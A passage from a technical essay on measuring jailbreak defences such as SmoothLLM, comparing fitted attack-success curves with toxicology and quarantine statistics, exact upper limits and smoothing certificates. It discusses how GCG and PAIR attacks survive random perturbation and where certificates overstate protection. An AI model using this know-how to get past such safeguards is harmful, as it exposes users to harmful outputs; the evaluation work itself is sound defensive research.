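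The curves hardly differ between the two measurements. At six characters, they all give a success rate between 22% and 26%. At 20 characters, however, the exponential's prediction is about 5,000 times the probit's, and the prediction of the curve with a floor is about 70,000 times the probit's. Toxicologists found similar gaps of several orders of magnitude when they extrapolated to very small risks.

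The gap comes from different assumptions about the toughest attacks. Beyond eight characters, the success rate falls by a factor of five for every four additional characters changed under the exponential, and by a factor of about nine under the logit. Under the probit, it falls by a factor of 19 over the first four, then 86, then about 400, because a normal distribution has very few members far from its mean. In a test of 200 prompts, 20 would survive eight changes, but the test wouldn't show whether a ninth change would stop them or whether they would survive any number of changes.

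### What the choice of curve does to the defence

Suppose a defender perturbs each prompt once, without a vote, and wants at most 0.1% of attacks to succeed. For each curve, the next table shows the perturbation strength needed to meet that target, and how often attacks would succeed if that curve were true but the defender had relied on the probit and changed 14 characters.

| Curve | Strength selected | True success rate at 14 characters |
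|---|---|---|
| Probit | 14 characters | 0.07% |
| Logit | 17 | 0.41% |
| Exponential after a shoulder | 20 | 0.89% |
| Logit with a 1% floor | None | 1.3% |

The real success rate would be about four times the target if the logit curve were correct, nine times if the exponential were, and 13 times if the curve with the floor were. If an attacker can keep trying and the attempts are independent, an even chance of at least one success takes about 1,000 attempts at a rate of 0.07% and 78 at a rate of 0.89%.

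The defender could use the most cautious strength, but heavier perturbation makes prompts harder for the model to understand. In an average prompt from the SmoothLLM experiments, changing 14 suffix characters takes about 25 swaps across the whole prompt, or q = 15%. Changing 20 takes 35 swaps, or q = 21%, and Robey and colleagues found that Llama 2 failed to understand some prompts even at 20%. The most cautious strength would also miss the target if the curve has a floor.

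### Why more data seldom settle the choice

An experimenter could try to tell the curves apart by taking a third measurement at 12 characters, where the probit predicts 0.5% and the logit 1.2%. If the logit is true, the experimenter would need about 900 independent prompts for a roughly 80% chance of ruling out the probit at the 5% significance level. This assumes that the first two points are known exactly, so a real experiment would need more prompts.

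A smaller test could easily fail to rule out any of the curves. Suppose that 2 of 200 prompts still succeed after 12 character changes. The logit then has the lowest AIC, but the probit's is only 0.6 higher and the exponential's 1.2 higher, which is too little to rule either out. The exponential and the curve with a floor both predict 2.0% success at 12 changes, so testing more prompts there could not distinguish them, however many were used.

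A floor in the success rate is easier to detect at higher perturbation strengths. With 500 prompts and 20 characters changed, we would expect five jailbreaks to still work if there is a 1% floor, and fewer than one if the exponential curve is right. With 100 prompts, a 1% floor would produce no successes 37% of the time, and the experimenter might conclude that the attack success rate had reached zero. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a 1% floor takes about 300 independent prompts.

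A floor of 0.1% would also make the defender's target unreachable in practice. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one jailbreak survive the perturbation would require testing about 3,000 prompts, but AdvBench has only 520 requests, some of them nearly identical.

In toxicology, several curves often fit the same data equally well. In *Appropriateness to set a group health based guidance value*, an EFSA assessment of two fungal toxins, six curves had the same log-likelihood to two decimal places, but their lower limits for the benchmark dose ranged from 3.0 to 12.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. *Risks for human health related to the presence of pyrrolizidine alkaloids*, an EFSA assessment of plant toxins in honey and tea, averaged six curves whose weights ranged only from 11% to 23%. Their benchmark doses ranged from 270 to 363 micrograms per kilogram a day.

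Those benchmarks are for a 10% extra risk, and the disagreement tends to grow as the risk gets smaller. *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions* (Das, 2016) compares five methods on lung tumours in rats that had breathed 1-bromopropane, an industrial chemical, with 50 rats at each of four concentrations. The estimates ran from 51 to 97 parts per million for a 10% extra risk, less than a twofold difference, but from 1.1 to 8.6 parts per million for a 1% extra risk, nearly eightfold.

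### Why a confidence interval can miss the error

A confidence interval around a fitted curve normally shows how much the result would vary if the experimenter repeated the experiment and fitted the same formula again. It does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Each 95% interval below, for the invented experiment at 16 characters, assumes that its own curve is the true one.

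| Curve | 200 prompts at each strength | 2,000 prompts at each strength |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.0002–0.11% | 0.002–0.016% |
| Logit | 0.03–0.6% | 0.09–0.22% |
| Exponential after a shoulder | 0.11–1.4% | 0.27–0.60% |

With 200 prompts, the logit's interval overlaps both of the others. With 2,000, none of the three overlap, so at least two must miss the true rate. Collecting more data at four and eight characters narrows each interval but doesn't show which one, if any, contains the true rate.

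Simulations can also fail to show how wrong the limits are when the fitted model is wrong. In *Benchmark dose calculations for PFAS exposure based on two data sets*, a study of long-lasting industrial chemicals, researchers fitted each model to the real data, generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted model and checked how often its limits were right. They note that this tests the limits only where the model is correct. Resampling real attack prompts avoids generating data from an assumed curve, but the experimenter still fits the same formula to every resample.

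Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models*, tested how fitting the wrong curve affects benchmark dose estimates. They simulated experiments from each of eight standard curves, with 25, 50 or 1,000 subjects at each of four doses, and fitted all eight curves to the results. Relying on a single wrong curve often put the lower limit for the benchmark dose well above the true value, and they found no pattern that predicted which wrong curves were harmless. In an example with 1,000 subjects per dose, only the true curve and perhaps two more general curves that include it as a special case performed acceptably.

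Choosing the curve with the lowest AIC is also unreliable. Fang and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which this method picked a wrong curve almost as often as the right one.

### When averaging helps

Bayesian model averaging did much better in these simulations. In the example with 1,000 subjects, the averaged lower limit nearly matched the limit from the true curve. But the true curve was always one of the eight candidates, and Fang and colleagues did not examine the upper limit that a defender needs.

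The invented experiment shows why the choice of candidate curves matters. After 2 of 200 prompts survive 12 changes, averaging by AIC gives the probit a weight of 32%, the logit 44% and the exponential 24%. The averaged curve first falls below the 0.1% target at 18 characters. This is much safer than the probit's 14, but if the exponential is right, the true rate at 18 is still nearly twice the target. If the true curve levels off at 1%, the rate at 18 is about ten times the target. Averaging misses this because none of the three candidates can level off above zero.

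Das simulated data from curves outside the standard eight and then averaged those eight. In one scenario, the typical estimate of the dose with 1% extra risk was about six times the true value with 25 subjects per dose, nine times with 50 and 13 times with 100. The estimates became more consistent as the sample grew, but they converged on the wrong value. The error also grew with sample size in two of the other five scenarios.

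Das proposes replacing the average with a flexible logistic curve that has two extra parameters, one for each half of the curve. In the same scenario with 100 subjects per dose, the flexible curve's typical error was about 30%. The comparison favours this method because Das generated all the data from the same family of curves. A perturbation experiment would also need enough data in the tail to estimate the extra parameter there, where few attacks survive.

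### Do separate changes act independently?

If we knew how changing characters stops an attack, we might be able to choose a curve without measuring the tail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra justify their exponential by assuming that each change has the same independent chance of hitting a critical character. Several features of real prompts violate that assumption, and they bend the curve in different directions.

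The first error is in the arithmetic, and it makes the defence look weaker than it is. Swaps never choose the same position twice, so each miss leaves a larger proportion of critical characters among those that remain. If 30 of a suffix's 96 characters are critical, as the fitted swap curve roughly implies, the exponential formula gives a 0.056% chance that 20 swaps within the suffix all miss the critical characters. The exact chance is 0.019%.

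Tokenisation can have the opposite effect, because one changed character can break up a whole word. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that, for the same proportion of corrupted text, random character changes altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. The first change in a word may therefore do much more damage than the next. Suppose a 96-character suffix consists of 24 four-character tokens. Ten random character changes would hit about nine different tokens on average, and ten more would add only about six. If the damage depends on how many tokens are broken, later changes have less effect and the tail is flatter than an exponential fitted to the first few changes.

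The size of the effect depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors and similar noise than those that use smaller pieces. A lighter perturbation can also do more damage than a heavier one. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted the letter A after every character of school maths problems, and one Qwen3 model's accuracy fell to 3.2%. Accuracy was higher with two As after every character. They attribute this anomaly to single As merging with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens, and it disappeared when they made every character a separate token.

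Redundant wording matters more for PAIR. Suppose a prompt contains four cues, any one of which is enough for the attack to work, and each cue's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of characters changed. If half of these attacks survive four changes, 9.7% survive eight, so the results would be almost the same as in the invented experiment. At 20 changes, 0.04% would still work, more than 2,000 times the probit's prediction. An exponential fitted only to the first two changes would instead overestimate success, predicting 25% at 20 changes, because most attacks survive the first two.

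Newer models may be better at using such cues. Zhuo and colleagues also tested inserting invisible characters. With one after each visible character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it was still 70.6%. Insertions leave the original letters in place, so text with swaps should be harder to read. Lin and colleagues found that perturbing whole words worked better than perturbing characters against PAIR, but worse against GCG. We would expect this if models can still recognise misspelt words.

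Whether the critical characters are adjacent affects the chance that a patch hits them, but not the chance that swaps do. If five adjacent critical characters are in the middle of a 96-character suffix, a ten-character patch placed at random within the suffix misses them all 84% of the time, and a 40-character patch does so 23% of the time. An exponential through the 84% figure would predict 50% for the 40-character patch, so it would overestimate how many attacks survive wide patches.

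The best evidence for the exponential also comes from Tao and colleagues, who fitted an exponential with a floor to the performance of many language models on noisy text. The form was adequate for character noise, though the rate of decline varied between models. For nine models that represent the meaning of sentences, the fitted curves imply that performance halves when 8% to 12% of characters change. Deleting whole words produced a slight shoulder, as if the deletions reinforced one another. However, the study measured average performance on ordinary text, and a curve that describes an average well may be inaccurate for the one attack in a thousand that survives.

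All of these effects rest on the assumption that perturbation can only hurt an attack. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random noise can disturb the wording that a model's refusals depend on if the model is already close to complying. They use this to explain why attacks on Phi-4 succeeded more often under SmoothLLM. They also predict, but did not test, that stronger perturbation would raise the success rate further. If they are right, every curve in the first table would be too low for such a model.

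### Can a guarantee stay inside the data?

Defenders of SmoothLLM's certificates could reply that the certificates do not depend on the curve's tail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra set ε at 5% or 10%, success rates that an experiment with 500 prompts can measure directly, and rely on the vote to reduce them. The voting theorem from Lin and colleagues likewise uses only α, the attack's failure rate on a single copy at the perturbation strength in use, so the curve's shape at other strengths does not affect it.

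This is a good reply, within limits. Suppose the defender in the invented example uses ten copies and wants the vote to stop 99.9% of attacks. If all prompts are alike, the vote meets that target as long as no more than about 14% of single copies succeed. The five curves fall to 14% at between 7.2 and 7.4 characters, so the defender would choose eight with any of them. The experiment already measured a 10% success rate at eight characters, so the defender could make the same choice without fitting a curve.

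The number of suffix characters changed varies from copy to copy, so the experiment has to cover the whole range the defence will produce. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study, 24 swaps change ten suffix characters on average, and fewer than 1% of copies have more than 15 changed. If the experiment measures success up to 15 characters, success rates beyond that point could lower α by at most one percentage point.

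The reply fails if success at the chosen strength is too high. When Phi-4's success rate under SmoothLLM was 38%, each successful attack must have worked on at least six of its ten copies. At least 23% of all copies were therefore jailbroken, so assuming an ε of 5% or 10% would have been wrong. A defence that uses only one copy per prompt has no vote to reduce the success rate, so a target of 0.1% again depends on the tail of the curve.

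The reply also depends on the prompts having similar success rates, because a few prompts that nearly always work would still win their votes even if the average success rate were low.

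## What can be guaranteed without trusting the fitted tail?

A defender can run attack prompts at the perturbation strength the defence will use and count how many succeed, without fitting a curve. This count supports a guarantee, though a weaker one than a fitted tail appears to offer.

### Limits from a simple count

Suppose x of n independent attack prompts succeed. The exact upper limit, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the success rate p at which x or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

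Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = x

If no attack succeeds, this reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For more than about 30 prompts, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might otherwise assume that it never happens.

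The table lists how many prompts a defender would need in order to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than a chosen figure.

| Highest acceptable rate | If none succeed | If one succeeds | If five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,510 |

These limits are one-sided. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the limit for no successes to about 3.7/n. Small samples rule out very little. In one experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), none of Phi-4's sampled responses to a prompt contained the flagged terms, but the interval reached 26.4%, which implies only about a dozen responses.

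The calculation doesn't require a dose-response curve, but it assumes that the prompts are independent. If 300 prompts consisted of 100 groups of three near-duplicates that always succeeded or failed together, a test with no successes would give a limit of 3% instead of 1%. If the judge catches only 90% of successes, the defender should divide the limit by 0.9. The judge's false positives can only make the limit too high.

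The defender also has to decide which prompts to count. *Efficacy of a postharvest treatment aiming at eradication of all developmental stages* assesses a carbon dioxide treatment for moths in potatoes. No insects survived, but the assessors allowed for those that would have died anyway, estimated from an untreated group. In the commercial trials, the upper limit on survival was 0.4% for larvae but 4.4% for pupae, because the effective number of pupae was small.

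For jailbreaks, this means counting only attack prompts that work without perturbation. If GCG succeeds against Llama 2 about 51% of the time, finding 299 working prompts would take about 590 attempts, which is more than the number of requests in AdvBench.

### Probit 9

Plant quarantine authorities have used this kind of test for decades. They may require evidence that a treatment kills nearly every insect in fruit before the fruit can cross a border. The best-known standard is probit 9, a mortality of 99.9968%, which leaves about 32 survivors per million. On Bliss's original scale, 9 is four standard deviations above the mean. Griffin (2013), in *Review of Phytosanitary Security Based on a Probit9 Treatment Standard*, traces the standard to a 1939 US Department of Agriculture circular about fruit flies.

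Researchers can estimate the dose from a fitted probit line, but they then typically have to confirm it on about 100,000 insects at the most tolerant life stage. Showing 99.9968% mortality with 95% confidence takes about 93,600 treated insects with no survivors, which matches the rule of three. In *Phosphine-Assisted Forced Hot-Air Treatment for Phytosanitary Disinfestation of Bactrocera correcta*, hot air killed all of an estimated 35,076 fruit fly eggs in 120 mangoes. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that mortality is at least 99.9915%, or at most 85 survivors per million.

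An estimate based on a single survivor is very imprecise. Griffin cites a calculation in which one survivor among 35,000 insects gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 159 survivors per million.

According to Griffin, no specific scientific data support probit 9 as a general standard, and critics have called it both too strict and too weak. Probit 9 sets the percentage of insects killed, but the danger depends on how many survive. If 1% of a shipment of 36,000 fruits were infested, a probit 9 treatment would leave an average of 0.012 survivors, and a milder probit 7.77 treatment would leave about one. A heavily infested shipment could contain many survivors even after a probit 9 treatment. Strong treatments can also ruin the fruit. Methyl bromide at the probit 9 level may seriously injure watermelons, but researchers found that a probit 8.4 treatment did not and still gave adequate protection.

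In *Commodity Quarantine Security*, Liquido, Miller and colleagues call probit 9 "the practiced dogma" and suggest limiting the probability that a shipment contains at least one surviving "reproductive unit", such as a mating pair. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the probability of at least one harmful response, which depends on how many attacks arrive. At a success rate of 0.1%, we would expect one harmful response from 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 from a million.

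Probit 9 itself is out of reach for jailbreak experiments. It would take about 180 independent attack prompts for every request in AdvBench, and prompts based on the same request are unlikely to be independent.

### What a steady decline adds

If attack success never rises as the perturbation gets stronger, an upper limit measured at one strength also holds at every greater strength. In the invented experiment, 2 of 200 prompts still worked with 12 characters changed, which gives an upper limit of 3.1%. That limit also holds at 20 characters, where the fitted curves predicted anything from 0.000015% to 1%. To justify a limit below 3.1% there without relying on the fitted curves, the defender has to test more prompts or a stronger perturbation.

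The same assumption lets an experimenter combine results from several strengths. Suppose 100 prompts all fail with 12 characters changed, another 100 fail with 16, and another 100 fail with 20. If the success rate at 20 characters is p, the rates at 12 and 16 are at least p, so the chance of seeing no successes is at most (1 − p)^300. The upper limit on p is then 1%, compared with 3% from the last 100 prompts alone.

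A steady decline is still an assumption, and Phi-4's higher success rate under SmoothLLM suggests it may not always hold. Testing at least one perturbation strength above the intended one partly checks this assumption.

Experimenters can also use the assumption to draw a curve between the tested strengths without choosing a formula. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm averages neighbouring results wherever they rise. For example, if equal-sized batches gave success rates of 10%, 4%, 6% and 2%, the algorithm would change them to 10%, 5%, 5% and 2%.

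*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) applies this algorithm to cancer drug trials, using curves built from many small steps. In simulations with seven dose-toxicity curves, Lee's two step-based methods had the lowest average relative error on four, all nonlinear. The method would need adapting for jailbreaks, because Lee measured toxicity on a continuous scale. It would not solve the problem of the tail either, because Lee's proof that the estimated dose converges on the true one requires repeated sampling in every part of the dose range.

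### Testing the whole defence

For a voting defence, the most direct test is to send each attack prompt through the complete system and record whether the final response is harmful. Each result includes the vote, so the defender doesn't need the binomial formula or its assumption that α is the same for every prompt.

A modest target takes little testing. The organisation in the case study by Kumarappan and Mehrotra wanted a defence success probability of at least 95%. It could demonstrate this, on average across similar attacks, with 59 fresh attack prompts if none succeeded. With ten copies of each prompt, the test would take 590 model responses and would not require values for k or ε. The organisation could not realistically confirm the failure rate of 1 in 48,000 that the certificate implies, because that would take about 144,000 prompts with no successful attacks.

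The prompts have to be fresh because the setting that does best out of several will have done so partly by luck. Suppose ten settings each let through 5% of attacks, and the defender tests each on a separate batch of 59 prompts. There is a 39% chance that at least one setting will block every attack in its batch and appear to meet the target. Retesting the chosen setting on new prompts would correct this.

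A good defence can also fail the test by bad luck. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that all 299 prompts will fail. Testing 1,049 prompts and allowing up to five successes raises the chance of passing to 57% while supporting the same 1% limit. The experimenter has to fix the number of prompts in advance, since adding more until the defence passes would invalidate the confidence level.

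*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. For example, if 30 prompts from each of ten attack methods all fail, the upper limit on each method's success rate is 9.5%. Averaging the ten limits also gives 9.5%, but treating the results as one sample of 300 gives 1%. The 1% limit applies only to an equal mix of the ten methods, so an attacker who used just one might still succeed up to 9.5% of the time.

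### Certificates that cover every small edit

A direct test covers only attacks like those in the sample, and some certificates have the same limitation. *Lumos* (2025) calculates statistical bounds on the proportion of safe responses from 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks per prompt. For Qwen3 4B, the lower bound was about 79% for several prompts, but the upper bound was 21% for three others. These bounds apply to randomly chosen jailbreaks, whereas an attacker would look for the most effective one.

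Randomised smoothing can provide a worst-case certificate. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, has a model classify each one, and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, no attacker can reverse it by changing r or fewer words of the original prompt. The largest such r is the certified radius.

The defence by Cheng and colleagues hides random tokens. Suppose each copy keeps h of a prompt's T tokens and an attacker edits r of them. The probability that a copy contains none of the edited tokens is

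z = C(T − r, h) / C(T, h)

The attacker can't affect those copies. On the remaining proportion, 1 − z, the worst possible outcome is that every majority verdict switches sides. The original majority is therefore certain to hold only if

majority share − minority share > 2 × (1 − z)

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2z on the right-hand side, which makes it easier to satisfy. In their preferred setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single edited token would appear in 70% of the copies and could in principle decide the vote. The correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because the margin can't exceed 1.

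The table compares the paper's reported radii with the largest radius its proof could support if every copy gave the same verdict. The third column is not in the paper. MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the proof | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
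| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The proof therefore doesn't support the reported radii, and the settings that could certify even a few edits make the model much less useful. The measured success rates don't depend on the theorem. When it kept 70% of tokens, the defence reduced GCG's success against Llama 3 8B from 84.2% to 1.2%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms and uses the correct condition, but multiplies its right-hand side by a factor γ between 0 and 1. γ is the greatest chance that a copy's verdict will change when the copy is exposed to an edited word. The paper approximates γ by the majority's share of the verdicts on the unedited prompt, assuming that those verdicts are roughly independent of whether a copy is exposed. The true γ could be higher, because an attacker would choose edits that change as many verdicts as possible. The approximation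 does little harm when nearly all the copies agree, because the estimate is then already close to 1.

The certified radii are small even with this approximation. They average 1.6 words for film reviews, 3.5 for news articles and 1.2 for maths problems. Wang and colleagues did not calculate radii for jailbreak prompts.

These certificates also take a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that they usually require tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and about 450 GPU-hours for their full set of certificates. Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 samples per input, with a confidence level of 95% instead of 99.9%.

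A success curve shows how often existing attacks survive the defender's random changes. A sound worst-case certificate would instead start from a prompt that the system classifies correctly and bound what an attacker can achieve by editing it. It would cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they make few enough edits. But if the certificate covers edits of only three or four words, a GCG suffix or a PAIR rewrite would usually exceed that limit.

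### A study design

A defender could fit the curve and choose a perturbation strength using one set of attack prompts, then test the complete defence on a fresh set. The plan below uses invented sample sizes and counts only prompts that succeed without perturbation.

| Stage | Test | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the curve | 300 prompts, ten copies at each of eight strengths | 24,000 |
| Check the judge | 300 fully scrambled prompts, one copy each | 300 |
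| Test the defence | 473 fresh prompts, ten copies each, followed by a vote | 4,730 |

For GCG with swaps, the eight strengths could be 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 suffix characters, which would cover a possible shoulder and the floor. For PAIR, the experimenter would set q instead.

For a fixed number of responses, more prompts generally provide more information than more copies of each prompt. If responses to copies of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 responses to 5,000 different prompts are equivalent to 5,000 independent responses. The same number of responses is equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones with ten copies of 500 prompts, and about 460 with 100 copies of 50 prompts.

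The first stage still needs several copies of each prompt so that a beta-binomial model can estimate how much prompts differ. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt, because the majority of three matched the majority of 20 about 95% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Three responses may be enough to label a prompt, but they can't show that it is harmless. An attack prompt that succeeds in none of three tries could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that most prompts produced no failures on several models with three responses each, and cautions that this does not measure reliability under sustained use.

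If the judge flags none of the 300 scrambled prompts, its false positive rate at that strength is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. People should also read every flagged response in the tail, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many successes the judge misses.

The final test would support a 1% limit if no more than one of the 473 prompts succeeded. A defence with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would pass about 92% of the time. The experimenter should report results separately for each attack method, including attacks adapted to the defence.

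Other researchers could check the analysis, or fit different curves, if the published results included:

- each prompt's number of successes and attempts at every strength, before and after the vote, including prompts that failed unperturbed;
- the number of suffix characters changed in each copy, and whether each harmless response was a refusal or a confused reply;
- the judge's measured error rates, the model version and the sampling settings;
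- every curve fitted, with its benchmark strength and upper limit, as well as any result from model averaging;
- the number of settings tried before the final test, and the exact upper limit from that test.
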